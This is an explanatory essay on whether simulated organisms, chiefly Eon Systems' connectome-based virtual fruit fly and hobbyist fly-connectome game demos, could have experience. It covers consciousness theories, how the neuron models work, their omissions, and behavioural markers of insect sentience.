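# Consciousness in Simulated Organisms

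## What it means to ask whether a simulated organism has experience

A simulated organism is a computer model of a non-human creature, real or invented. It has a controller that turns sensory signals into commands for movement, and usually a body that carries out the commands and an environment around the body. Neuroscientists build such models of worms and flies to test ideas about how nervous systems produce behaviour. Artificial life researchers invent creatures and watch them evolve. Most of this work has nothing to do with consciousness. But some of the models now walk, feed and clean themselves, and a few have controllers based on the wiring of a real animal's brain. People who watch them have started to wonder whether the models experience any of it.

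The best-known case is a fruit fly. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a neurotechnology company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly and explained how it works in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The fly follows taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to groom when virtual dust has gathered on it, walks on and eats. Activity in a simplified model of a fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, determines which of these it does, and separate controllers move the limbs. "We don't know what its experience is", the company wrote in its *Announcement* (2026), adding that nobody does and that it takes the possibility seriously. The remark conflates the question of what the fly's experience is like with the question of whether it has any.

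The worry came back in September 2026, when hobbyists connected a new map of the male fly's nervous system to video games. Patrick Mineault, a neuroscientist, replied in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that virtual fly brains are not conscious. In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, Webb (2026) also thought it unlikely that the fly's connectome (the map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses) could feel anything, but still felt that something was wrong. To judge these claims, we first need to be clear about what "conscious" means in them and exactly what is supposed to be conscious.

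### Experience and its neighbours

A system has experience, or phenomenal consciousness, if there is something it is like to be that system. The wording goes back to the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who asked in 1974 what it is like to be a bat. For example, there is something it is like to taste sugar, but presumably nothing it is like to be a banana. Butlin (2026), in *Consciousness and AI*, similarly distinguishes experiences, which feel some way to their subject, from brain processes that occur without the person's awareness.

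Even a creature that had only one faint sensation of warmth, and no thoughts about it, would have experience. Writers use the vocabulary differently, which makes some disagreements look bigger than they are. Webb reserves "sentience" for the capacity to feel, which is what this section calls experience, and "consciousness" for self-awareness, which a fly could easily lack even if it had experience.

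Whether a simulated organism has experience is a separate question from how intelligent it is. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and nobody needed to know whether it felt anything to explain how. *The Morphospace of Consciousness* (Arsiwalla, Solé and colleagues, 2017) warns against equating consciousness with general intelligence. It describes intelligence as a capability for particular tasks, which need not be tied to staying alive. So how well a fly model plays a video game such as Mario does not show whether it feels anything.

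Experience is also different from responding sensibly to the world. Arsiwalla and colleagues point to patients in a vegetative state, who are awake without being aware. Dreamers, conversely, have vivid experiences but hardly respond to anything around them. The difference is easy to see with the virtual fly. The essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that the video would look much the same if the fly followed only three rules: if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise, walk forward.

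Suffering is experience that feels bad to whoever has it. Anything that suffers therefore has experience, but a creature might see light and feel warmth without finding either unpleasant. It is easy to attribute suffering too early. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, describes a program by the software engineer Alex Wormuth in which the fly connectome plays the shooting game *Doom*. Whenever the fly takes damage, the simulation sends a pulse to two dopamine-releasing cells as a punishment signal, meant to change what the network does next time. Pain also changes later behaviour in animals that feel it, but a full description of the pulse, including which cells received it, how strong it was and what changed afterwards, would not establish whether anything hurt.

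### Evolved, trained and copied creatures

Simulated organisms get their behaviour from different places, and this affects what the behaviour can be evidence of.

Some simulated organisms are products of simulated evolution. An animat is a small simulated creature, not modeled on any real animal, whose control network develops through many rounds of mutation and selection on a task. In a typical set-up, fewer than a dozen on/off units steer the animat left and right to catch some falling blocks and dodge others, and the best scorers leave slightly altered copies of themselves. Everything in the resulting network is there because it helped with this task or came along with something that helped.

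Other simulated organisms learn their behavior. In the whole-body fly that Vaxenburg and colleagues published in 2025, a detailed virtual body walks and flies under controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error until it earns more reward. The body follows a real fly's anatomy, but nothing inside the controller needs to resemble a fly's brain.

To build a connectome model, modellers copy the network from a real animal's connectome and assume or fit most of the neurons' other properties. For example, the brain model in Eon's fly, which Shiu and colleagues built in 2024, uses the connectome of an adult fly and, as Mineault explains, gives every neuron the same settings.

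Eon's fly combines a brain model based on a connectome with legs moved by controllers that learned to imitate the walking of real flies. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross, who contrasts Eon's fly with the 2025 fly, which used reinforcement learning and no connectome. This contrast is fair for the brain model but less fair for the legs. A viewer cannot tell from the screen how either part is controlled. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* covers a preprint in which a network based on a worm's connectome drives a virtual fly's body.

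### The fly, the program or the chip

Suppose someone asks "is the simulated fly conscious?" while Eon's fly is eating. They could mean the modelled organism, which has six legs and stands in front of a slice of banana. They could mean the running program, which calculates the fly, the ground, the dust and the forces on every joint. Or they could mean the chip, whose transistors switch on and off.

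When Arsiwalla and colleagues write about simulated consciousness, they mean consciousness in the modelled organism. They imagine virtual agents that meet the same functional criteria as living ones, but only within the simulation, and that cannot perceive or communicate with anything outside it. They add that nobody yet knows how such agents could acquire consciousness.

The simulated organism, the program and the hardware are distinct candidates for having experience, and they can differ in number. For example, one program might simulate a hundred flies on a machine with four processor chips. There would be a hundred subjects if the simulated flies had experience, one if the program did, and at most four if the chips did. None of the chips would belong to a particular fly.

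Suppose someone thinks that tasting sugar consists in performing certain computations, and suppose the single fly's brain model performs them. This person will say that the modelled fly has experience. They will probably say that the whole program does not, because most of it simulates the physics of joints and ground, and a program does not have an experience just because one part of it does. They will say that the chip is running something that has experience, but that it won't be when it is running a spreadsheet instead.

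Someone else may think that only a thing's own physical causes and effects count. For them, the modelled fly is not a serious candidate for having experience, because its legs and neurons are just a way of describing what the transistors do. The chip is a candidate, but their judgment about it may be the same whether it runs the fly or a spreadsheet. These two people could disagree about whether the fly has experience while agreeing on every fact about the video and every line of the code.

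### Whether computation could be enough

Much of the disagreement is over computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for experience, whatever the system is made of. It grew out of a broader functionalism in the philosophy of mind, which defines a mind by its functional organisation. On that broader view, as Butlin recounts, very different physical systems could have the same mental states. If computational functionalism is correct, running on silicon does not by itself count against a virtual fly having experience.

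The view does not imply that ordinary computers can have experience, because the right computations might include some they cannot perform, such as Butlin's example of analogue computation. It also does not imply that any program with a fly's wiring has experience. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics who works on animal sentience, discusses a much more demanding case in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*. He starts from OpenWorm, a project to emulate the whole nervous system of a nematode worm in software, and imagines successors that work up to a mouse. He thinks an emulation that re-created all the same computations as a sentient brain might also achieve a form of sentience.

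Eon Systems concedes that its simulated fly largely lacks learning, hormonal changes and internal state, so hunger, for instance, does not change how it reacts to food. A functionalist can therefore doubt that this fly feels anything while still expecting that a sufficiently faithful simulation would. According to Gizmodo, Eon believes that a perfect simulation of a human brain would be conscious.

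People who reject computational functionalism hold that running the right computations is not enough for experience. Biological naturalists say that experience needs an organic, living substrate. On their view, a program that matched a fly's brain spike for spike would have no experience, and improving the program would not change that. But one can also reject functionalism without giving life a special role. Butlin places integrated information theory outside both camps because it makes experience depend on properties that are neither computational nor distinctively biological.

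### Three theories, three places to look

Integrated information theory is one of three theories that are fairly definite about what to check. It concerns a physical system's causal power over itself, and how much of that power would be lost if the system were cut at its weakest point. According to the theory, a set of units has experience only if it is more integrated, in this sense, than any set that overlaps it, regardless of how intelligently it behaves.

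According to global workspace theory, experience depends on a store of limited capacity whose contents are available to many specialised processes at once. A creature would lack experience on this theory if its taste signals went straight to its mouthparts and its touch signals straight to its grooming legs, without passing through such a store.

According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. On this view, a fly that represented a banana but never represented itself as tasting it would have no experience of the taste.

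If an engineer moves the simulated fly to a new type of chip without altering the program, nothing relevant to global workspace or higher-order theories changes. But the hardware's causal structure, which determines consciousness according to integrated information theory, may change completely.

### Why a fly is harder than a person

Scientists who study consciousness in people rely heavily on what people tell them. For example, they flash a word so briefly that a volunteer sees it on some trials and misses it on others, ask which trials were which, and compare the brain activity. Neither a fly nor a model of one can report what it saw, which also makes it hard to apply theories of consciousness to them. Butlin notes that the evidence for these theories comes largely from humans and other primates, and that it seemingly cannot establish how similar to them another system has to be, or in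 what respects, to be conscious. Experiments on human volunteers do not show, for instance, whether a shared store that links three processes counts as a global workspace or whether it would have to link thirty.

Behaviour therefore has to stand in partly for testimony, but in a simulation behaviour is suspect as evidence. The gaming problem, which Butlin takes from Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), is that a marker (a feature that goes with experience in humans) loses its value as evidence when someone trained or built the system to display it.

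Anyone with the simulation program can read the state of every model neuron at every moment, which nobody can do in a living fly, but they have no way to tell from those readings whether the simulation has experience. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, neuroscientist Caitlin Lienkaemper grants that a highly detailed simulation of a human brain could in theory be conscious. She also thinks that no current theory is developed enough to make a measurement of consciousness trustworthy, and that predictions that hold for human brains might not hold for machines.

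Her example at least starts from an original that has experience, but whether worms and flies have experience is disputed. Cogburn, in *The Simulation That Failed*, thinks *C. elegans*, a nematode with 302 neurons, is likely not conscious in any robust way, although it follows chemical gradients and moves differently when hungry. Birch's imagined series of emulations ends with a mouse, whose living brain he takes to be sentient. His interview with 80,000 Hours also covers whether simulating the brain of a worm or a fly would create a mind equally sentient to the biological one. Equal sentience could mean that both feel something or that neither does.

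Doubt about whether an animal has experience compounds with doubt about whether a model of it preserves whatever is responsible. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a living fly a 50% chance of having experience and thinks that, if it does, a certain model has a 20% chance of preserving whatever is responsible. The model's resemblance to a fly then supports a probability of 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. Better modelling can raise the 20% towards 100%, but the result will never exceed the 50% given to the living fly. An animat copies no living animal, so a case for its experience would have to rest entirely on what its network is or does.

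The question may also have no answer for some systems. Butlin reports an argument from philosophers, including Peter Carruthers and David Papineau, who start from the idea that being conscious just is having the physical properties that constitute consciousness in humans. If a system had only some of those properties, it could be neither true nor false that it is conscious. A connectome model of a fly resembles the fly in some respects, and the fly resembles a human in some respects, so if borderline cases exist, we would expect such models to be among them.

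## How simulated worms and flies produce their behaviour

A program makes Eon's fly walk up to a slice of banana and eat it by repeating a short cycle about 67 times per simulated second. Some parts of the cycle come from a real fly's nervous system and others from the programmers. We need to know which are which before we can treat the behaviour as a sign of anything going on inside the fly.

### Once round the loop

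When the fly's front leg touches the banana, the program registers the contact and makes the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire. This step is called sensor encoding. Someone has to set how fast the neurons fire for that amount of sugar, because wiring diagrams don't include firing rates. Eon Systems chose such numbers by hand and admits that the choices are somewhat arbitrary.

The program then calculates what all the model neurons do over the next 15 milliseconds, as spikes (brief electrical pulses) travel from the sugar-sensing neurons to the neurons they connect to, and on through the network.

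The program then translates the activity of a few neurons into simple commands, a step known as motor decoding. A living fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body. Eon uses two of these for steering, one for forward speed and a small group for grooming the antennae. For feeding, it reads MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's extendable mouthpart.

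The commands go to a virtual body with 87 joints. Controllers already trained to walk convert commands such as "forward and slightly left" into forces at the joints, and a physics engine calculates how the body moves over the same 15 milliseconds. The leg's movement changes its contact with the banana, and the program feeds the new contact back into the sensory neurons. Eon warns that a 15-millisecond cycle may be too slow for some behaviours.

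Simulations use the connectome mainly in the network update. Programmers also use it to identify which neurons they can stimulate and read, but it doesn't show how strongly a touch should excite those neurons or how sharply the fly should turn when they fire.

### The equation for one neuron

The brain in this loop comes from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They built it from leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which are about the simplest model neurons that still resemble real ones. Such a neuron adds up its input, gradually loses what it has accumulated, and fires if the total gets high enough. Two equations describe it:

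dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the voltage across the neuron's membrane and dv/dt is how fast it changes. V_rest is the voltage the neuron returns to without input, −52 millivolts (mV). The input the neuron is receiving is g, also in millivolts. T is 20 milliseconds and sets how slowly the voltage responds, and τ is 5 milliseconds and sets how quickly the input fades.

When an upstream neuron fires, the program waits 1.8 milliseconds and then adds a weight to g. The weight is the number of synapses between the two neurons times 0.275 mV, and is negative if the upstream neuron is inhibitory. If v reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires, and v drops back to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

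Take a resting neuron that receives 100 synapses from one excitatory neighbour. Each spike from the neighbour adds 100 × 0.275 = 27.5 mV to g. In the first millisecond, the voltage rises by 27.5 / 20, or about 1.4 mV, and g shrinks by a fifth to 22.0. In the next millisecond the voltage rises by only (22.0 − 1.4) / 20, or about 1.0 mV, because the input has faded and the neuron has started to leak. Suppose a second spike arrives 5 milliseconds after the first:

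| Time (ms) | Input g (mV) | Voltage v (mV) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.5 | −52.0 | First spike arrives |
| 1 | 22.0 | −50.6 | |
| 2 | 17.6 | −49.6 | |
| 3 | 14.1 | −48.8 | |
| 4 | 11.3 | −48.3 | |
| 5 | 36.5 | −47.9 | Second spike adds 27.5 to the remaining 9.0 |
| 6 | 29.2 | −46.3 | |
| 7 | 23.4 | −45.1 | |
| 8 | 18.7 | −44.3 | Threshold passed: the neuron fires, v returns to −52 and g to 0 |

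With the first spike alone, the voltage would have peaked at about −47.5 mV and then fallen back towards its resting level. A single spike can make a resting neighbour fire only if roughly 160 or more synapses connect the two neurons.

Inhibition works differently in the model than in a living brain. Every model neuron rests at −52 mV until something stimulates it. An inhibitory spike pushes a resting neuron's voltage below that level, but the neuron would not have fired anyway, so nothing downstream changes. Inhibition therefore affects only neurons that excitation has already reached.

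The complete model consists of these equations for 127,400 neurons, which differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit.

### Why the worm has not been easier

The worm *C. elegans* looks like a better place to start because it has only 302 neurons, and researchers mapped its wiring in 1986. In 2011 volunteers started OpenWorm, a project to simulate the whole animal. Its contributors built c302, a model of the nervous system, and Sibernetic, a separate physics engine that represents the worm's muscles, elastic body and surrounding liquid as thousands of particles. In 2024 a team led from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published BAAIWorm, which connects realistically shaped model neurons to a soft three-dimensional body. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as living worms do.

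Nobody has yet turned the 1986 map into a simulated worm that does everything a real worm does, because modellers don't have enough recordings of what the worm's neurons do to set the numbers in their equations. The best recordings cover about half the neurons in worms that are held still and less than a third in worms that move freely. Moving worms are harder to record because they swing their heads by nearly twice the head's width every second and twist their bodies into shapes that no current algorithm can follow. Computing power is not the obstacle, since Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons.

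The equation above also fits the worm's neurons poorly, because most of them pass on smoothly varying voltages instead of firing spikes. Shiu and colleagues cite experiments in which the anatomical connections alone did not predict well how activity spread through the worm's nervous system, since some signals travel outside the synapses. So even a very small animal's complete connectome does not determine what its nervous system does.

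### A whole fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu and colleagues got surprisingly far with almost no fitting, given the worm's history. They took the connection weights from synapse counts in a female fly's connectome, and used another group's software predictions of which chemical each neuron releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits. They took the electrical properties from earlier studies. The only value they chose themselves was the 0.275 mV per synapse, which they set so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second drove MN9 to about 80% of its maximum rate.

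The wiring clearly contributed to MN9's response. With the real connection weights, stimulating the sugar neurons at that rate activated MN9 in every simulation. When the researchers randomly shuffled the weights among the connections, the same stimulation activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations.

A better test is whether a model predicts something that nobody built into it. Researchers had associated a class of fly taste neurons, called Ir94e neurons, with attraction to low concentrations of salt, but in the model these neurons suppressed MN9. Shiu and colleagues then engineered living flies whose Ir94e neurons fire under red light, and the light made the flies less likely to extend their proboscis to weak sugar. The model had also suggested that strong sugar would overcome this suppression but not the suppression caused by bitter taste, and the living flies behaved this way too.

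The grooming circuit gave a similar result. One group of touch neurons in the antenna connects directly, through 78 synapses, to a neuron that triggers grooming, yet hardly activates it in the model. Imaging in living flies confirmed this. The activation is probably weak because the touch neurons also excite three inhibitory neurons that cancel their effect, although the researchers had tested this explanation only in the simulation.

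Some of the model's failures show what it leaves out. Living flies extend their proboscis when experimenters activate a cell type called Phantom, but the model did not predict this. Phantom seems to work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, and the model's neurons are silent at rest, so there is no ongoing inhibition for Phantom to remove. The model also missed the role of a cell type called Usnea, which probably depends on neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that the model does not include.

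The results hardly depend on the fitted constant. When Shiu and colleagues raised or lowered it by 30%, accuracy fell from 91% to 88% or 85%. The results depend more on an assumption about glutamate, a chemical that can excite or inhibit neurons in flies. Shiu and colleagues assumed it always inhibits. When they treated it as excitatory instead, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

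### What the 95 per cent measured

Eon's announcement, which Human Progress reproduces, says this model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". Futurism repeated the figure, saying that the model predicted a simulated fly's motor behaviour with that accuracy. But Shiu and colleagues' model had no body, and overall, 91% of the 164 predictions they could check against experiments were correct.

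The 95% probably comes from one set of these experiments. For each of 106 types of neuron from the fly's feeding region, the researchers used the model to predict whether activating it would make the fly lift its proboscis. Of the 11 positive predictions, 10 were right, and of the 95 negative predictions, 91 were right, for a total of 101 out of 106, or 95%.

This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the cell types do not lift the proboscis. Answering "no" every time would have been right 92 times, or 87%. Finding 10 of the 14 cell types that do lift it is still a real achievement for a model with a single adjustable number. The model's accuracy on predictions outside this set of experiments is 84%. None of these figures covers walking, searching for food or anything else a viewer would recognise as the behaviour of a whole fly.

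### What Eon claimed and what it released

The company claimed much more in public than in its technical description. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote "We've uploaded a fruit fly", and Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes him as calling the result "a real uploaded animal". The announcement, as excerpted by Human Progress, attributes "multiple distinct behaviors" to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics".

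Eon released the video, a technical post and the code of its brain model. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted in March 2026 that the code was based on the model Shiu and colleagues had already published, and that Eon had not released the new part, the connection between the brain and the body. Without it, outsiders could not check how much the simulated fly's behaviour depended on the hand-chosen numbers.

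The claim about circuit dynamics is true of one part of the behaviour, the fly's switching between eating and grooming. When dust activates the touch neurons in the antennae, activity passes through the copied wiring to the neurons that trigger grooming. Activity from the sugar-sensing neurons reaches MN9 in the same way. These are the two circuits that Shiu and colleagues tested against living flies, so the switching is the best-supported part of the demonstration.

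In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, handle the detailed coordination of the legs. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that Eon simulated none of them. The trained controllers keep the gait regular whatever the brain model sends. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* explains that they can turn a noisy or badly timed signal into a normal-looking step.

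The video also shows a flickering brain beside the fly. According to Carboncopies Foundation, the flickering comes from a model of the visual system alone, which is different from the model that moves the fly. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that Srinivas Turaga's team at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia built the visual model by taking the wiring of the fly's visual system and training 50 versions of the network to see as keenly as a fly. The activity in these networks agreed almost entirely with data from 26 studies of living flies. But Eon calls the visual activity in its fly somewhat "decorative", because it hardly affects what the fly does. For example, the fly would not flee from a dark object that grew rapidly in front of it, since Eon had not yet implemented escape in the body.

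### Flies trained to move like flies

A virtual fly can move convincingly without a copy of a real fly's neural wiring. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes how researchers there worked with Google DeepMind on the whole-body fly of 2025. They recorded real flies walking and flying, then trained an artificial neural network by rewarding it for similar movements. The trained network moves the virtual body like a real fly's, following a simple steering signal.

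In Janelia's article, Roman Vaxenburg, who led the project, compared the trained network to "a little brain". The network controls the body, as a brain does, but the simulation resembles a fly because of the recordings that the network learned to match and the anatomy of the body.

Trained controllers and connectomes can also be combined. The Transmitter reports that Turaga hopes to replace the artificial network with one constrained by the wiring of the fly's brain and nerve cord, and that John Tuthill at the University of Washington has used a similar approach to identify a circuit that seems to control walking. If Turaga succeeds, a copied nervous system could produce a simulated fly's steps as well as its choice between walking and eating.

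### The male fly and the video games

For that, modellers need a map that joins the brain to the nerve cord, which they got in September 2026. Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* describes a connectome of an adult male fly with 166,700 neurons and 124 million synaptic connections. It is the first connectome of a fly's full central nervous system with the brain and nerve cord intact, so researchers can follow a circuit from the eyes to the legs. The team cut the nervous system into 66 pieces and spent a year imaging them with seven electron microscopes.

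Within days, hobbyists had it playing games. In Alex Wormuth's version of *Doom*, each frame of the game becomes brightness signals for 3,335 visual neurons and colour signals for another 811, according to Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026). The program then translates the network's activity into turning, moving forward and shooting. Flies have no neurons for shooting, so Wormuth had to choose which activity would fire the gun.

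His program also includes a simple form of learning. When the character takes damage, the pulse to the two dopamine neurons changes the strength of almost 4,200 connections in the mushroom body, the fly's memory centre. PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* reports Wormuth's warning that nothing yet shows the model learning to survive longer, and that an earlier version failed tests of conditioning. In a New York Times story carried by Business Standard as *From dancing to playing poker* (2026), he said that the fly had managed to kill an enemy but he did not think it had learned that it needed to.

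Other people made the simulated fly steer Mario into a wall, trade bitcoin, and parallel park a car after hundreds of failed attempts. Mark Unthank, who built the version that parks, said the aim was to find "the dumbest thing we can make it do".

Mineault mentions a Reddit user who suggested that people were subjecting the virtual fly to torture. Al Bayan's *ذبابة أسيرة الإنترنت.. تلعب وتُعاقب ثم تذهب إلى العمل* explains that the word appeals because it gives the scene a victim and makes us feel vaguely guilty. The article insists that no conscious fly is trapped in the machine, and compares the connectome to a metro map, which shows the lines and stations but not who is travelling or what they feel. The comparison fits the games less well than it fits the connectome as a data file, because in the games a program simulates activity travelling along the connections.

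Mineault's first reason for reassurance is that he saw no complete path from sensation through the connectome to movement in most of the demonstrations whose source code he could find. One simulated fly plays *Beat Saber*, a game in which the player slices blocks in time to music. Its creator said it was overtrained on one song and could not play others. The fly makes little use of what it sees. In other projects, programmers trained a very flexible controller on top of the connectome or let training change the network itself, which in Mineault's view makes the connectome "beside the point".

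Suppose a programmer trains a decoder to press the right button at each moment of one song, using the activity of 166,700 neurons. With so many varying signals, training can often find some combination that gives the right presses, even if the network is wired quite unlike a fly's brain. The programmer could check whether the wiring matters by shuffling the connection weights, as Shiu and colleagues did, and retraining the decoder. If the decoder does just as well with the shuffled network, the fly's wiring contributed nothing to the score.

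None of this shows that the simulated network feels nothing, because the network runs whether or not the game uses it. To judge whether it feels anything, we have to look at what it contains and lacks.

### What the models leave out

These omissions apply to the brain model of Shiu and colleagues and, for the most part, to Eon's fly. A computational functionalist has to ask whether each omission changes a computation that experience depends on.

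- **Synaptic strengths and differences between neurons.** The model uses the number of synapses as a stand-in for their strength and gives every neuron the same electrical properties. This costs accuracy: Timothy Currier of Stanford University told The Transmitter that similar connectivity does not let you predict similar function. But living flies also differ somewhat in their wiring, and if flies have experience, it presumably survives such differences. So errors here seem more likely to change what a model would experience than whether it experiences anything.

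- **Electrical synapses.** Some neurons pass current directly to one another, and the microscope images behind the connectome do not show where. The neuroscientist Eve Marder warns that modellers who ignore these connections will miss many parallel pathways. This could matter more than errors in strength, because it affects which parts of the brain can influence each other at all.

- **Plasticity.** The connections never change, so Eon's fly could taste the same banana a hundred times and learn nothing. Adriane Otopalik of Janelia thinks that change with experience is "what makes a brain a brain". Still, people with severe amnesia cannot form lasting new memories and nobody doubts that they have experiences, so a lack of learning is weak evidence against experience in the moment. It counts more heavily against the idea that a virtual fly comes to dread its punishments.

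- **Neuromodulators.** In an animal, substances such as dopamine and serotonin change how whole circuits respond, and in people they affect wakefulness and mood. Shiu and colleagues' model treats the neurons that release them as ordinary excitatory neurons. A burst of dopamine in this model just pushes the next neurons closer to firing, so calling it reward or punishment would add nothing to the description. If experience depends on something like a state of arousal, the model has no obvious equivalent.

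- **Internal body states.** In a living fly, hunger adjusts the sugar-sensing neurons, but Eon's fly has no energy to run out of. This may not matter for simple sensations such as seeing light. It matters a great deal if pleasure and suffering depend on how well an animal's needs are being met, since the model has no needs.

- **Ongoing activity.** A living brain is active all the time, even in a dreamer who takes in very little from outside. In Shiu and colleagues' model nothing fires until someone stimulates it. Even when the sugar neurons fired 200 times a second, only 455 of the 127,400 neurons became active, and the other 99.6% of the brain stayed silent. If experience depends on activity that a brain sustains by itself, this omission is probably the most serious.

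## What lifelike behaviour can and cannot show

Eon's simulated fly walks up to a slice of banana and eats it, despite whatever its brain model leaves out. Behaviour is most of the evidence we have about what living animals feel. When a dog steps on a thorn, yelps and then limps, we conclude that its paw hurts. Pain makes people limp, and dogs and people inherited their nervous systems from common ancestors, so it would be odd if the same injury made both limp for unrelated reasons.

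The limp is a marker of pain, and most claims about experience in animals rest on markers like it. Before we apply such markers to a simulated fly, we need to know how well they work for living animals.

### From people to animals

*The search for invertebrate consciousness* (Birch, 2020) discusses a rule that the philosopher Michael Tye proposed for inferring feelings from behaviour. If an animal behaves as people do in the same situation, and a feeling causes the behaviour in people, we may infer that the same feeling causes it in the animal. The inference fails if we have reason to think that something else causes the animal's behaviour. Tye calls such a reason a defeater.

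Without defeaters, the rule would be far too permissive. Birch points out that a rat's spinal cord can learn to avoid harmful stimuli even when it is no longer connected to the brain. Many animals stop trying to escape something unpleasant after repeatedly finding it inescapable, even when a way out appears. This behaviour, called learned helplessness, looks like despair, but Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *The exploration of consciousness in insects* that experimenters have produced it in headless cockroaches.

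The weight of a marker depends on how much more likely the behaviour is with experience than without it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that bees have experience. The person also thinks bees would be 80% likely to show a certain ability if they had experience and 20% likely if they did not. On learning that bees have the ability, the person should raise the estimate to (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2), or 50%. If bees would be 80% likely to show the ability either way, the estimate should stay at 20%.

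Common descent is also weaker evidence of consciousness in insects than in dogs. A bee's brain has about a million neurons and is organised very differently from ours, and the bee's ancestors may have evolved many of their abilities separately.

### Birch's theory-light approach

A researcher could apply a theory of human consciousness to animals, which Birch calls the theory-heavy approach. The best-supported theories, such as global workspace theory, rest on experiments with people who can report what they see, and describe a complete human system that no other animal has. If researchers loosen the requirements until a bee could meet them, the human evidence no longer shows that meeting them is enough for consciousness.

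Tye takes the theory-neutral approach of inferring experience in animals from their similarities to people, without assuming any theory of consciousness. The difficulty is with defeaters, which are differences that would undermine the inference. For example, insects have no cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the human brain. Whether this is a defeater depends on whether experience needs a cortex, and we can't settle that without a theory of some sort.

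Birch proposes a theory-light approach, which assumes only that a cluster of mental abilities is easier to use on something perceived consciously than on something perceived unconsciously. He calls this the facilitation hypothesis. Supporters of most theories of consciousness can accept it, though it rules out the view that conscious perception makes no difference to what a mind can do.

Trace conditioning, which means learning that one event follows another after a gap, may belong to the cluster. In experiments by Robert Clark and Larry Squire, people heard a tone and felt a puff of air on the eye a second later. Those who noticed the pattern learned to blink at the right moment, but those who were distracted by another task and could not say afterwards how the tone and the puff were related did not. Such people could still learn to blink when the tone and the puff overlapped, although researchers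 disagree about whether that simpler learning also needs awareness.

Another candidate is rapid reversal learning. Travers, Frith and Shea showed volunteers arrowheads followed by a target on one side of a screen. Some volunteers consciously saw the arrowheads. For others, the arrowheads were masked, meaning that a second image followed too quickly for them to be aware of the first. The arrowheads biased everyone's responses in the direction they pointed. But only volunteers who consciously saw them learned, within 100 trials, which side the target usually appeared on, and adjusted when the experimenters reversed the pattern.

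Birch's remaining candidate is learning to link stimuli from different senses, such as a smell and a sound, but it has weaker support. One group reported in 2018 that people could learn links between sights and sounds they perceived unconsciously, although Birch suspects that some of them consciously heard a sound without recognising the word.

No single ability would settle the matter, because a critic could always say that an insect manages it without experience. Birch therefore wants researchers to look for the whole cluster of abilities and then try masking. Suppose a mask stops bees from learning across a gap, learning quick reversals and connecting smells with shapes, but leaves simpler learning intact. People show the same pattern, and experience would be a good explanation of it in bees. The pattern would also be evidence that the mask had removed the bees' awareness, which they cannot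 report.

Bees have some of the abilities in the cluster. When the links between colours and nectar are reversed, they learn the new links in well under 100 trials. Honeybees can connect an odour with sugar that arrives about five seconds later, but nobody has shown that they learn the length of the gap, which is what seems to need awareness in people. Bumblebees that have found sugar alongside a circular pattern of scent later prefer visible circles. As of 2020, nobody had tested whether masking removes these abilities in bees, and Birch did not take a side on whether bees have experience.

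### Optimistic bees and false alarms

Chittka and colleagues look for signs of emotion in insects as well as mental abilities. In one experiment they describe, bumblebees learned that a blue target on the left held sugar water and a green target on the right held none. The experimenters then showed them a turquoise target in the middle. Bees that had just received an unexpected droplet of sugar water flew to the turquoise target sooner than other bees. People in a good mood also tend to expect the best from an ambiguous situation. The effect in bees depends on dopamine. Chittka and colleagues cite later tests that favoured an emotion-like bias over the explanation that the extra sugar simply made the bees more motivated or attentive.

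In another experiment, bumblebees foraged among artificial flowers, a few of which held plastic crab spiders. When a bee landed on a flower with a spider, padded pincers held it briefly and then let it go. Afterwards the bees hesitated in front of flowers and turned away from many that were safe. Chittka and colleagues compare these false alarms to hallucinating a spider. That is a lot to infer from the result, because any detector, even a smoke detector, gives more false alarms when it is made more sensitive.

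Other bumblebees kept returning to roll small coloured balls, although they got no sugar for it. Young bees did this more than old ones, just as young mammals play more than old ones. Bees usually give up on an empty flower after a few tries, so the rolling was probably rewarding in itself. This does not show that the rolling was pleasant, but the behaviour is harder to explain than learning to find food.

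Chittka and colleagues conclude that results like these make it increasingly probable that insects have experiences, but do not prove it. They also consider the objection that someone could program a robot without experience to do all the same things. They reply that engineers know in advance which behaviour they want and produce it with different components and computations from those in animals. Face-recognition software, for example, does not show that people recognise faces without consciously seeing them.

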